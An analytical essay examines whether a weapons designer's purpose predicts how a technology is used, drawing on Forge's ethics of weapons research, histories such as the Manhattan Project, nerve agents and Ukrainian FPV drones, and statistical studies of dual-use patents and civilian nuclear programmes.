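Military officials have called recent wars, such as the one against ISIS in Iraq and Syria, the most precise in history, but Andresen (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict*, points out that they killed thousands of civilians. He blames the law, because the states that wrote its main protections for civilians nearly fifty years ago did not design them for wars in which armies rely heavily on air power and enemy fighters live among civilians. His account suggests that accuracy removes only one cause of civilian deaths and that the others lie largely outside the designer's control, though it does not show that less accurate bombs would have killed fewer people.

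Galliott, who writes about autonomous weapons, thinks designers could address some of those other causes. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. He suggests that such a weapon could recognise the Red Cross symbol and abort a strike, or carry a list of schools, hospitals and religious sites that it must not attack. A safeguard like this might have saved the warehouses in Afghanistan. But an attacker who changed the software's instructions could use it to find hospitals instead of avoiding them. The safeguard's value would depend on who controlled the software, so Forge's argument about the bridge and the hospital applies to this proposal too.

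### What the designer can know

A designer who can't justify her work by the nature of the weapon has to appeal to circumstances, and Forge concedes that circumstances can justify a good deal. He thinks the Soviet factories that built T-34 tanks in the Second World War were right to do so, because the Soviet army needed them to fight the Germans. But the Soviet Union also used T-34s to suppress the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian Revolution of 1956. A factory worker in 1943 could be fairly sure that the tank she was building would be used against the Germans, but the designer's work also made all the later tanks possible.

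A weapon may be misused decades after it is designed. Early in the Second World War, the German army's standard infantry weapon was a Mauser carbine designed in 1898. The *Einsatzgruppen*, the killing squads that followed the army into the Soviet Union, carried the same weapon when they murdered at least a million people. Forge doesn't hold Paul Mauser responsible for those murders. He thinks a designer is responsible for particular killings only if she had reason to believe that people would use her weapon in the conflict where those killings took place. But he holds her responsible in any case for providing a means to kill, which he thinks she cannot justify without knowing how others will use it.

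In *The Real Costs of War*, a chapter from a later book, Forge gives what he calls a practical argument that even a designer already living through a just war doesn't know enough to justify her work. She has to justify it when she decides to join the project, and at that point nobody can estimate the costs and benefits of a war of any significant length. Forge admits there may be exceptions, namely short wars fought by coalitions with overwhelming force. But a coalition like that doesn't need a new weapon, and the war would be over before anyone could design one. Forge also believes that states go to war for their own interests and not for moral reasons, so a designer has no assurance that her own government won't use the weapon for aggression.

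Forge's conclusion has become stricter over the years. In *The Morality of weapons research* (2004), he allowed exceptions if there was "a strong assurance" that the results would serve only as a just means in a just cause. In 2007 he said he would like to endorse refusing war research under any circumstances, but he still advised young scientists that they could do it when their country faced an immediate threat of aggression. In *Designed to Kill* (2013), he held that every attempt to justify such work fails. His chapter in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, also from 2013, still mentions "exceptional circumstances", but a footnote adds that in fact they never arise.

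In a review of Forge's 2019 book *The Morality of Weapons Research*, Leveringhaus says that it only subtly revises Forge's earlier work. He summarises its position as holding that inventing or improving weapons is neither permissible nor excusable. Forge had been more willing to excuse inventors in 2007, when he wrote that we need not judge Kalashnikov or Watson-Watt harshly, because until the atomic bomb it was unclear how far people could reuse work from one context in another.

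Forge's moral standard seems to have changed less than his estimate of what a designer can know. Even in 2004, an engineer who needed a strong assurance that her weapon would be used only in just ways would have had great difficulty getting one. Forge later decided that nobody could ever get such an assurance, which eliminated the exceptions.

It isn't clear that a weapons designer should need an assurance that her weapon will have only justified uses. Forge sometimes applies that test, but at other times he asks whether the weapon will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. The T-34 tank shows how the two tests differ. If it contributed as much to the defeat of Nazi Germany as Forge supposes, it very probably prevented far more deaths than it caused in East Germany and Hungary. The design would then have been worth having, even though some of its uses were unjust.

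Forge could reply that the designer could not have known this in advance, since nobody can calculate the harm a new weapon will do. But unknown uses may also prevent harm. Another country might later need the same tank to resist an invasion. If the designer knows nothing about later uses, it is hard to see why they should count against the weapon instead of not counting at all.

Forge follows the philosopher Bernard Gert in distinguishing between moral rules, which forbid us to harm people, and moral ideals, which encourage us to prevent harm but don't require it. One reason for the distinction is that a person can avoid harming anyone, but nobody has the time or money to help everyone. On this theory, a designer has to justify agreeing to design a weapon but not refusing to, even if people later die because they lacked it.

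Galliott rejects this asymmetry. He thinks that people with more power and resources have a greater duty to act when problems arise, and that arms companies are unusually well placed to foresee the risks of their products and build in limits. He even suggests that a designer may sometimes do wrong by refusing work that the public has approved. He also worries about what a ban would take away. For instance, he thinks soldiers may use lethal force where tear gas would have been enough, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use the gas as a method of warfare. Forge replies that if everyone obeyed a ban on AI weapons there would be no such weapons, and that this would be good.

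*Science and the Morality of Weapons Research* (2021) argues that without weapons research there would be no wars, large or small. This is hard to believe, since many of the killers in the Rwandan genocide of 1994 used machetes, which are farm tools. Even if the claim were true, no individual designer could end weapons research. She can only decide whether to add one more design to those that already exist, and somebody else might produce that design if she doesn't.

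The hardest case for Forge is one he raises himself. A nuclear scientist lives in a country that a powerful nuclear-armed state has branded a rogue. If she helps to build a bomb, she may prevent an invasion or even a nuclear strike. She may also keep in power a regime that later uses the bomb against its neighbours. In 2007 Forge presented this as a problem for the view that scientists should always refuse, and he did not solve it. His later position implies that she should refuse. His theory can explain why she would not be to blame if the invasion came, but her blamelessness would not reduce the number of deaths. Anyone comparing dangers has to count the expected deaths from refusing as well as from building, and both depend mostly on what the two governments are likely to do.

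### Deaths that the designer does not intend

Kalashnikov's way of calming himself resembles the doctrine of double effect, which can permit a harm that is foreseen but neither intended nor used as a means, if the good at stake is large enough. The doctrine does not easily cover the enemy soldiers a rifle kills, because a rifle protects a country by killing or wounding attackers, or by threatening to, so the harm is the means to the good effect. Aquinas thought that someone who kills in self-defence need not intend the attacker's death, but that is hard to say of an engineer whose task is to make a rifle more deadly. She needs a different defence, perhaps that soldiers may intentionally kill an aggressor's soldiers.

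The doctrine applies better to the civilian deaths in Iraq. Those deaths did nothing to protect the Soviet Union, so Kalashnikov could honestly say that they were neither his aim nor his means. Designing the rifle might therefore have been permissible if defending his country was important enough to outweigh such deaths. But to judge that in 1946, he would have needed some idea of how many there would be. So even someone who thinks intentions matter a great deal has to ask how people will use the weapon later, a question Forge says a designer can't answer.

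Uniacke points out that a person who foresees that an action will have both a good and a bad effect should try to achieve the good one without the bad. In her example, a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve towards one pedestrian to avoid hitting several people. The driver should at least sound the horn. A weapons designer could similarly try to restrict who uses the design and for how long.

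In 2007, Forge proposed that weapons designers form a collective, work only when their country is under immediate threat, and insist on keeping the patent or copyright. They would license the design to state-sponsored manufacturers until the threat had passed, and any leftover weapons would then have to be destroyed. Forge accepts that people may call this utopian.

Using a patent to control a weapon also has practical problems. A government at war could take the patent, and foreign manufacturers could ignore it, much as people copied the AK-47. Patents also usually last only about twenty years, so one on Kalashnikov's rifle would have expired before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. An inventor normally has to publish how an invention works in order to patent it, which would spread the knowledge that Forge wants to contain. Secrecy, or control over parts that are hard to make, might work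 better for a complicated missile, but hardly for a rifle that a small workshop can copy.

If such an arrangement worked, designers could have the assurance Forge asked for in 2004. His total ban therefore depends partly on the belief that no institution can keep a design under control.

### From purpose to context

Forge holds that weapons designers must justify their work and truck designers need not, because the purpose of weapons is to kill. But he accepts that harm is sometimes justified, so purpose alone can't show that designing a weapon is always wrong. His conclusion that it is always wrong also depends on the claim that nobody can foresee which governments and armed groups will get hold of a design, or what wars they will fight with it. If designers could foresee this, some of them could justify their work by Forge's own standard.

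Anyone who knew Kalashnikov's purpose in designing the AK-47 could have predicted that people would shoot each other with it, but would have had little idea who would do the shooting or how many people would die.

But Forge probably exaggerates how little a designer can know. A designer can foresee that a weapon will do harm without knowing which wars it will be used in. Kalashnikov could have foreseen that a reliable, easily made rifle would spread to many armies, and that some of them would fight unjust wars, even though he could not have predicted the insurgency in Iraq.

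A lasting design does not always remain dangerous. The longest-lived weapon design Forge knows of is the onager, a one-armed catapult that he says the defenders of Syracuse used in 212 BCE. Enthusiasts still build onagers from the original plans, but no army has any use for them. A designer can therefore learn something about future harm by asking how easily other people could copy her weapon and how soon a better one is likely to replace it. The answers would have been a better reason for Kalashnikov to refuse to design the AK-47 than his ignorance of the future was.

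## What happened to technologies whose makers had a clear purpose?

Kalashnikov's rifle at least did the kind of thing he designed it to do. Other technologies have done things their makers never wanted, and people often cite them as proof that we can learn nothing from a maker's purpose. Several makers left a good record of their aims, so we can compare those aims with what happened, and ask who controlled the work and what changed along the way.

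### The Manhattan Project

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, feared that the Germans would build an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom months earlier. Szilard drafted a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, and the American bomb programme grew partly out of it. From 1942 the US Army ran the programme as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. The scientists who designed the bomb could only advise on whether to drop it.

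Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, had convinced himself that the Allies could stop Germany from using an atomic bomb only by having one too and threatening to retaliate. He never envisaged dropping it, even on the Germans. Bruce Miller's blog post *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005) quotes this reasoning from Rotblat's 1985 article.

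The bomb's sponsor, the Army, already had a different purpose from Rotblat's before he arrived at Los Alamos. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this down four decades later and didn't claim to remember the exact words, but Groves himself told a government hearing in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge of the project. Japan was also a possible target by May 1943, when the committee that oversaw the project discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific.

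Late in 1944 it became clear that Germany had given up its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that much of it was invented, but they still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Many of the other scientists had also joined because of Germany, and Rotblat asked several of them why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat believed most of the project's scientists had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

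Germany surrendered in May 1945. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the government's Interim Committee concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, submitted a protest. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that fear of a German bomb had been the "main motivation" for American scientists to start the work. They had a reason to stress this, since they were arguing against an attack on Japan, but Rotblat's account agrees with theirs.

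The Franck Report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement, and that without an agreement an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration. It also answered the argument that Congress and the public would want a return on the money spent, pointing out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas it didn't use and that the public seemed to accept this.

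Arms Control Wonk (2011) reports that Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers, including Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, found these recommendations unpersuasive. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. Teaching American History's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* puts the deaths at 80,000 in Hiroshima, counting only those who died at once, and 35,000 in Nagasaki. Many more died of burns and radiation in the following months.

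The Chicago scientists based their forecasts mostly on circumstances. Physicists everywhere knew the basic science, the Soviet Union was bound to have uranium somewhere in its territory, and the great powers distrusted each other. Franck and colleagues concluded that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, and that other nations might overcome its head start in three or four. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, though spies had helped it. Other forecasts were less accurate. The scientists thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be ten years away, but the one that destroyed Nagasaki two months later was about that powerful. They also doubted that the American public would support using such a weapon, and 85% approved in a Gallup poll in August 1945.

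In a speech to the Los Alamos scientists in November 1945, published by the laboratory as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), Oppenheimer offered an explanation for why the work continued once Germany was out of the race. He listed the motives people had given, such as fear of the enemy, curiosity, a sense of adventure and the belief that the United States was the safest place to develop such weapons. The fear, he said, had worn off a little as victory became certain. But he thought that in the end they had done the job because it was an "organic necessity". He said a scientist believes that it is good to find out how the world works, and so "cannot stop such a thing".

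Rotblat did stop, so Oppenheimer's claim can't be literally true of every scientist. In *Organic Necessity*, the philosopher Davis Baird (2000) points out that physicists in 1939 could have worked on other things. But he suspects that people feel strongly compelled to pursue research once they see that it will probably lead to tremendous power, even if they expect no good to come of it. He doesn't try to prove this for the bomb. A weaker version of Oppenheimer's claim is easier to believe, which is that enough people in a project that large will always have some reason to carry on. Los Alamos didn't need Rotblat, and his departure could hardly make anyone else reconsider, because he had to keep his reasons to himself.

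Anyone who knew in 1943 that the scientists were building an atomic bomb could have guessed that somebody might drop it on a city. Knowing why they were building it would have made the forecast worse, because their purpose suggested that the bomb would be used against Germany or not at all. The Army's plans and the state of the war were better guides. Timing may partly explain why the scientists' purpose was a poor guide, since the target might well have been German if they had finished a year earlier.

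### Insecticides and fertiliser

In 1936 the German government wanted farmers to grow more of the country's food, and Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the company IG Farben, was looking for better insecticides. One of his new substances, tabun, killed insects extremely well but also made him and his assistant ill. It was the first nerve agent. A recent decree required companies to report any invention of possible military value, so IG Farben told the army, which made the discovery secret and later paid for a factory that had produced about 12,000 tons of tabun by 1945.

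Germany never used the nerve agent tabun in combat. Historians give several reasons, including that Hitler's advisers mistakenly believed the Allies had nerve agents too. Iraq used tabun against Iranian soldiers in 1984. In 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with a mixture of chemical weapons, probably including nerve agents, and killed as many as 5,000 people.

Something similar happened in Britain in the 1950s. ICI sold an insecticide that proved too poisonous for farm use, government scientists at Porton Down took an interest in it, and related substances became a second family of nerve agents. Neither company had set out to make a weapon, but in both countries industry passed its most poisonous discoveries on to the state, which was preparing for war. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter observe in *Creative Uses of IT* that harmful uses are difficult to assess in basic research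 and become easier to judge as a technology develops. Schrader could hardly have known in advance which of his many substances would interest an army, but the risk was plain once one of them had poisoned him.

Synthetic ammonia had military and civilian uses at the same time. Around 1900 farmers depended on natural nitrates from Chile for fertiliser, and scientists warned that the supply would run out. Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. The chemical company BASF funded and controlled the development, and in 1913 it opened a factory at Oppau to make fertiliser.

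BASF was making ammonia for fertiliser when the First World War began. Explosives also need nitrates, and the British blockade cut Germany off from its supply in Chile. In the autumn of 1914 Carl Bosch, who had led the work at BASF, promised the government that the company would turn its ammonia into nitrates for munitions. Without them Germany would probably have run short of shells long before 1918. After the war the factories went back to fertiliser, and in 1921 a store of it at Oppau exploded and killed more than 500 people. By common estimates, nearly half of humanity now eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen.

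Haber and Bosch's original purpose predicted the main use of their process over a century quite well, but it predicted poorly what BASF would make from 1914 to 1918. Predicting that required knowing about the blockade.

### Hobby drones

Small drones with cameras began as toys and tools for photographers. Hobbyists also raced them, wearing goggles that showed the view from the drone, which gave this type the name "first-person view", or FPV. The Chinese company DJI held over 90% of the world's consumer drone market in June 2024, according to EUISS's *Security and competitiveness* (2025). DJI said it did not want anyone to use its drones in combat, and in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine. Soldiers kept getting the drones through other dealers.

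Hobbyists, model-aircraft builders, engineers and entrepreneurs started Ukraine's drone effort, according to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2026). The state soon became their main customer. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and that more than 500 companies made 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025. The Warsaw research institute OSW (2025) gives a forecast of more than 4.5 million for 2025, but for drones of every kind, including somewhat over two million FPV drones. By either count, output grew several hundredfold in three years, and it was still growing in 2026. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, which is an increase of about 270%, not the 370% in the headline.

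Estimates of the harm differ partly because they count different things:

| Source | Measure | Share due to drones |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's security council, January 2026 | Russian army's losses | 60% (FPV drones only) |
| Kyiv Independent, 2026 | All battlefield casualties | About 80% (small drones with explosives) |
| Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, September 2026 | Battlefield strikes | Over 95% (all drones) |

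The first figure comes from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), the second from the Kyiv Independent, and the third from Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. The third figure counts strikes, which may hit empty vehicles, so it needn't conflict with the other two. All three come from Ukrainian officials or a Ukrainian newspaper, and Ukraine has reasons to promote its drones. But even the lowest figure would make a weapon derived from a racing toy the main cause of Russian losses.

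The design purpose changed as well. At first, soldiers tied explosives to drones built for filming or racing. The war created demand for armed drones, so engineers now design FPV drones as weapons from the start. For a drone that leaves a Ukrainian factory today, purpose predicts use almost perfectly. Someone who compared purpose and use only in 2025 would conclude that purpose was an excellent guide and miss that wartime demand had changed it.

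### From bombs to maps

The Global Positioning System is the usual example of a military technology that became peaceful. The US Defense Department approved it in 1973, and its first director, Bradford Parkinson, wanted a system that could guide five bombs into the same hole and work with a cheap receiver. The Air Force controlled the satellites.

Civilians got access to GPS through political decisions. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board, and President Reagan announced that civilian aircraft would be able to use GPS. The military then deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, until President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000. By then receivers had become cheap, and they soon went into cars and phones.

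Hannah Fry's remark about missiles and pizzas leaves out the thousands of bombs that GPS guided in Iraq in 2003. The system's original purpose was a good guide to what the armed forces would do with it, but not to the uses that billions of other people would find for it.

### When things went as planned

Many inventions do roughly what their makers wanted. Edward Jenner introduced vaccination in 1796 to protect people from smallpox. Doctors and governments used it for that, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated.

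Purpose can predict harmful uses just as well. During the Second World War, American scientists working for the government developed the proximity fuse, a small radio device that makes a shell explode when it comes near its target. The Navy wanted it for shooting down aircraft and began using it for that in January 1943. Commanders at first kept it out of land battles because the Germans might have copied a dud. In December 1944, a German offensive in Belgium made the risk seem worth taking, and they fired the shells over infantry. The military situation determined when and against whom they used the fuse, but almost anyone could have seen that it was a weapon.

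Some weapons, such as the American poison gas that the Chicago scientists mentioned, have never killed an enemy in war. The United States held the gas mainly to deter the other side from using gas, and never fired it. But in December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari, and more than 80 servicemen died from exposure to the gas.

The hydrogen bomb is another example. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints a 1954 letter in which Oppenheimer describes the advice that a committee of scientists he chaired gave the government. In October 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the committee unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the bomb because its members thought it might weaken the United States. President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead. The committee never raised the question again and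 turned to solving the technical problems. The United States tested a full hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed. Here too the sponsor's decision counted for more than the scientists' wishes, but this time nobody has used the resulting weapon in war.

The hydrogen bomb is dangerous even though it has never been used in war. Fallout from a test in 1954 injured Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The larger danger is a war fought with such bombs, and 74 years without one is too short a record to rule out a yearly chance of 2 or 3%. Even if the chance had been 4% every year, there would have been about a 5% chance (0.96⁷⁴) of getting through those 74 years without such a war.

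### Why the examples don't give a rate

The table sorts each technology by what its makers wanted the technology itself to do, not by what they hoped it would achieve. The atomic bomb therefore counts as a means to harm, even though Rotblat hoped that nobody would use it. A technology counts as "used to harm" if someone has deliberately used it, or a weapon that came out of the work on it, to hurt people in war.

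| | Used to harm | Not used to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Makers wanted a means to harm** | Atomic bomb, proximity fuse, GPS | Hydrogen bomb, American poison gas of the Second World War |
| **Makers wanted something else** | Insecticides that led to nerve agents, synthetic ammonia, hobby drones | Smallpox vaccine |

Three of the five technologies in the top row (60%) did harm in war, compared with three of the four in the bottom row (75%). Taken at face value, these figures would absurdly imply that designing a weapon is safer than designing a fertiliser.

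The list of examples overrepresents reversals, in which a peaceful invention became a weapon, because historians, like philosophers, prefer them to ordinary cases. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 peaceful inventions end up as weapons, and that historians write about 80% of those but only 2% of the other 950. A reader will then come across 40 reversals and 19 uneventful cases, so reversals will make up about two-thirds of the cases she reads about, although the true rate is 5%.

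Collecting more famous examples would repeat the error. The weapons side of the table is also incomplete, because governments keep many projects secret and few people remember the ones that failed. It is also unclear what should count as one case. Schrader's work could count as one insecticide programme that led to a weapon, or as hundreds of substances of which only a few did. The right-hand column is provisional, since tabun would still have belonged there in 1983.

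The cases can still show that a technology's use can change, and how. In several of them, a government or army found a new use for an existing technology after a war or the threat of one. But to learn how often this happens, researchers would have to list technologies before knowing what became of them, and follow them all.

### What patents can measure

Patent records come closer to such a list. A patent normally cites the earlier patents it builds on, so researchers can count how many military inventions are later cited in civilian patents. *Dual use inventions* (Caviggioli, De Marco and colleagues, 2022) did this for inventions from 2002 to 2012. It counted an invention as military if its patent had a weapons classification, belonged to a defence agency or a firm with at least half its revenue from arms, or contained certain military words. This gave 63,615 patent families, each a group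 of patents that protect one invention in different countries.

Civilian patents later cited 42% of these military patent families. For example, a Tesla patent for a shield to protect car batteries builds on inventions for armoured vehicles. The share was only 26.3% in the field that includes weapons and ammunition, but 64.1% in electrical engineering. Civilian patents were also more likely to cite inventions that spanned more technical categories.

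An earlier study, *Investigating the capabilities and the competitiveness of the EU* (Caviggioli, De Marco and Scellato, 2020), measured knowledge transfer in both directions, using about 10 million patent families from 2002 to 2015. After adjusting for the much larger number of civilian inventions, it found that transfer from civilian to military work was 3.6 times as high as the reverse. The unadjusted figures suggest the opposite, because civilian patents had cited about half of the military inventions, while military patents had cited 1.4% of the civilian ones. But there were more than a hundred times as many civilian inventions as military ones, so each military invention had far more chances of being cited by a civilian patent.

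Acosta, Coronado and colleagues (2020), in *Civil-Military Patents and Technological Knowledge Flows into the Leading Defense Firms*, studied 106,181 patent applications by the largest defence companies, also looking at knowledge flows in both directions. Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, used similar data and found no difference in how fast military and civilian technologies spread, although most scholars had expected military ones to spread more slowly.

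These studies avoid the worst of the selection problem because they include thousands of unremarkable inventions that historians would be unlikely to mention. But governments keep some military inventions secret, and a citation doesn't prove that anyone learned anything. Caviggioli and colleagues cite an older survey of inventors, which found that only about half of citations reflected a real flow of knowledge. *Guns and butter*, an article based on 116,097 defence patents, describes its own citation measure as noisy.

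More important, a citation shows that knowledge passed from one invention to another, but it doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. If a weapons maker cites a patent for a better battery, the battery may end up in a missile or in a field hospital. So the 1.4% figure is not the probability that a civilian invention will become a weapon.

The patents suggest that both purpose and context matter. Inventions in the field closest to weaponry crossed into civilian use less often than other military inventions, perhaps because something designed to kill has fewer other uses. But the differences between countries were larger. Civilian patents cited 64.7% of the military inventions first filed in the United States and only 5.0% of those first filed in Russia. This may be partly because inventors elsewhere seldom read or cite Russian patents. As another possible reason, Caviggioli and colleagues note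 that the Soviet Union kept military and civilian research apart, and Russia's defence industry has largely continued to do so, whereas the US government spent heavily on basic research at universities that worked for both military and civilian purposes.

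## Does a civilian nuclear programme lead to the bomb?

The effect of purpose is easier to test with nuclear energy than with patents, because the harmful outcome is easier to define. Almost every state that builds a power reactor says it wants electricity. Only a few dozen states have built one, so researchers can list them all and check which ones later tried to make a bomb and which did not. A state's declared purpose may not be its real one, since a government that wants a bomb has good reason to say it wants electricity. But outsiders often have little other evidence, so it is useful to know how well the declaration predicts what the state later does.

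The declaration is hard to check because power reactors and bombs need some of the same materials. An enrichment plant raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits easily. Most power reactors need only a few per cent, but the same kind of plant can reach the level of about 90% that suits a bomb. Reactors also produce plutonium, which reprocessing can recover from the spent fuel for use in reactors or bombs, as in Forge's example.

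In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The United States and other suppliers then trained foreign scientists and provided reactors to countries that promised to use them peacefully. Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from that reactor, and described the explosion as peaceful. This is another well-known case of civilian technology contributing to weapons development, like the insecticides that led to nerve agents.

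### Counting agreements

In his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether countries promised more peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. He used a list of more than 2,000 agreements to share nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful use. For each country and each year from 1950 to 2000, he counted how many agreements had entitled the country to such help so far. He then fitted a Cox model, which estimates how various factors change the *hazard*, meaning the rate at which countries without a weapons programme start one. The model took account of wealth, industry, military disputes, alliances and several other factors.

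Each extra agreement was associated with an 11% higher hazard of starting a weapons programme and a 12% higher hazard of acquiring a bomb. When Fuhrmann used a different list of dates for the weapons programmes, the figures were 12% and 8%. Argentina had received 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, when it began a weapons programme according to his main source. With eight more agreements, its hazard of starting a programme should rise by about 130%, because increases in a Cox model multiply. Fuhrmann gives the rise as 88%, which is eight times 11%.

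Fuhrmann attributes the pattern to what earlier scholars called "technological momentum". Civilian help leaves a country with trained people, equipment and officials who have an interest in nuclear work. This makes building a bomb cheaper and more tempting, even if nobody wanted one at the start. South African policymakers said their weapons programme came out of a "technological can-do mentality", which resembles Oppenheimer's explanation of why the Los Alamos scientists carried on. In *Spreading Temptation*, the published version of the study, Fuhrmann (2009) argues that even training scientists raises the risk, and that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

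Even on Fuhrmann's figures, a country's circumstances matter more than any single agreement. The hazard of starting a weapons programme was nearly ten times as high for a state with a long-standing rival as for a similar state without one. About 22 extra agreements would produce the same increase. The 2009 article also finds that peaceful assistance is most likely to lead to weapons when the recipient faces a security threat.

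The 11% figure can't hold at every level, because Japan had received 122 agreements by 2000, and 122 increases of 11% would multiply the hazard more than 300,000 times. The figure also depends heavily on the other factors in the model. Without them, each agreement raises the hazard by less than 2%, presumably because some of the largest recipients, such as West Germany, Japan and Italy, were rich countries that never started a weapons programme. The 11% figure relies on an estimate of what those countries would have done with fewer agreements, and there are few similar countries to compare them with.

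Governments may also seek civilian nuclear help because they already want a bomb. Fuhrmann removes a country from the main analysis once its weapons programme begins, so agreements signed afterwards can't inflate the result. But a government still deciding whether to build a bomb may already be seeking nuclear technology. In his dissertation, Fuhrmann found that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive nuclear technology.

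### Counting reactors

Nicholas Miller (a political scientist, not the philosopher who replied to Pitt) reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He counted only reactors for generating electricity, leaving out agreements and research reactors. His main data run from 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, to 2000. For each country in each year, he checked whether it started seeking nuclear weapons the following year. To count as seeking them, a country had to take an important step, such as making a cabinet-level decision or developing equipment that has no other use.

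Miller defined an energy programme in two ways. His published rates imply the following numbers of weapons programmes:

| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

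States with nuclear energy programmes were slightly less likely than others to seek the bomb, if a programme is dated from when its first reactor starts running. Miller himself points out that they were more than twice as likely to do so if it is dated from the start of construction. The reversal is due entirely to three weapons programmes that started while a reactor was still under construction.

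The narrower definition is better for studying what reactors make physically possible, because a half-built reactor produces no plutonium. But a country that is building one is already training engineers and dealing with foreign suppliers. Fuhrmann's explanation depends on those activities, so the broader definition is better for testing it. The broader definition is also better for judging whether to believe a government's announcement, because the announcement comes before the reactor produces electricity.

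Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, and wealth and industry make a bomb easier to build even without reactors. To account for this, Miller ran nine statistical models, combining three measures of energy programmes with three sets of other factors. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven of the nine, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 95% level in any of them. Under the broader definition, a state with an energy programme had 1.4 times the odds of seeking weapons after controlling for wealth and industry. Having enough heavy industry multiplied the odds by about seven.

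Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, because signing an agreement is different from building a reactor. Miller notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which sought nuclear weapons at some time. Fuhrmann can count these countries as recipients of civilian help that later sought a bomb, while Miller counts them as countries that sought one without having an energy programme. Both descriptions are accurate, and because there have been so few weapons programmes, five countries make a great difference to the results.

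### Fifteen weapons programmes

The table contains only 15 starts, so chance alone could have produced large differences between the rates. Under the broader definition, the rate with an energy programme is about 2.5 times the rate without one (rough 95% interval 0.8 to 8). Under the narrower definition, the ratio is about 0.7 (0.1 to 5). Miller's data therefore don't show that energy programmes are harmless, though they make it hard to argue that reactors usually lead to bombs.

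The dates are also uncertain, because governments hide their weapons programmes. Pakistan's first power reactor began operating in December 1972, eleven months after the country launched its weapons programme. If it had launched the programme in 1973, two weapons programmes would have followed an operating reactor instead of one. The yearly chance would then have been 0.34% with an operating reactor and 0.23% without, which reverses the result. Fuhrmann's two sources sometimes disagree by much more than a year. One dates the start of Iraq's programme to 1982 and the other to 1973.

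Miller counts Iran as having an energy programme when it began seeking a bomb, though he thinks this classification is questionable. Work on Iran's power reactor at Bushehr began in 1975 but stopped during the war with Iraq, and Iran began seeking a bomb during that war. In Miller's simplest model for the broader definition, leaving Iran out lowers the estimated odds ratio from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the result is no longer close to statistical significance.

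Getting the order of events wrong can make reactors look much more dangerous than they are. Seventeen countries sought nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, and ten of them had a nuclear energy programme at some point while doing so. But in five of the ten (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan), the weapons programme came first. Those governments may have built power reactors to help them get a bomb, or simply because they also wanted electricity.

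Better records of dates would not solve the problem that governments choose whether to have reactors. Countries that build them may be less interested in weapons for reasons that no model includes, and Miller accepts that he cannot rule this out. CSIS, a Washington research institute, discusses the same problem in studies of the Nonproliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Some states join because they never wanted a bomb, while others join reluctantly and then find themselves constrained. The two groups look the same in the records, and the reluctant states have good reason to pretend they never wanted a bomb.

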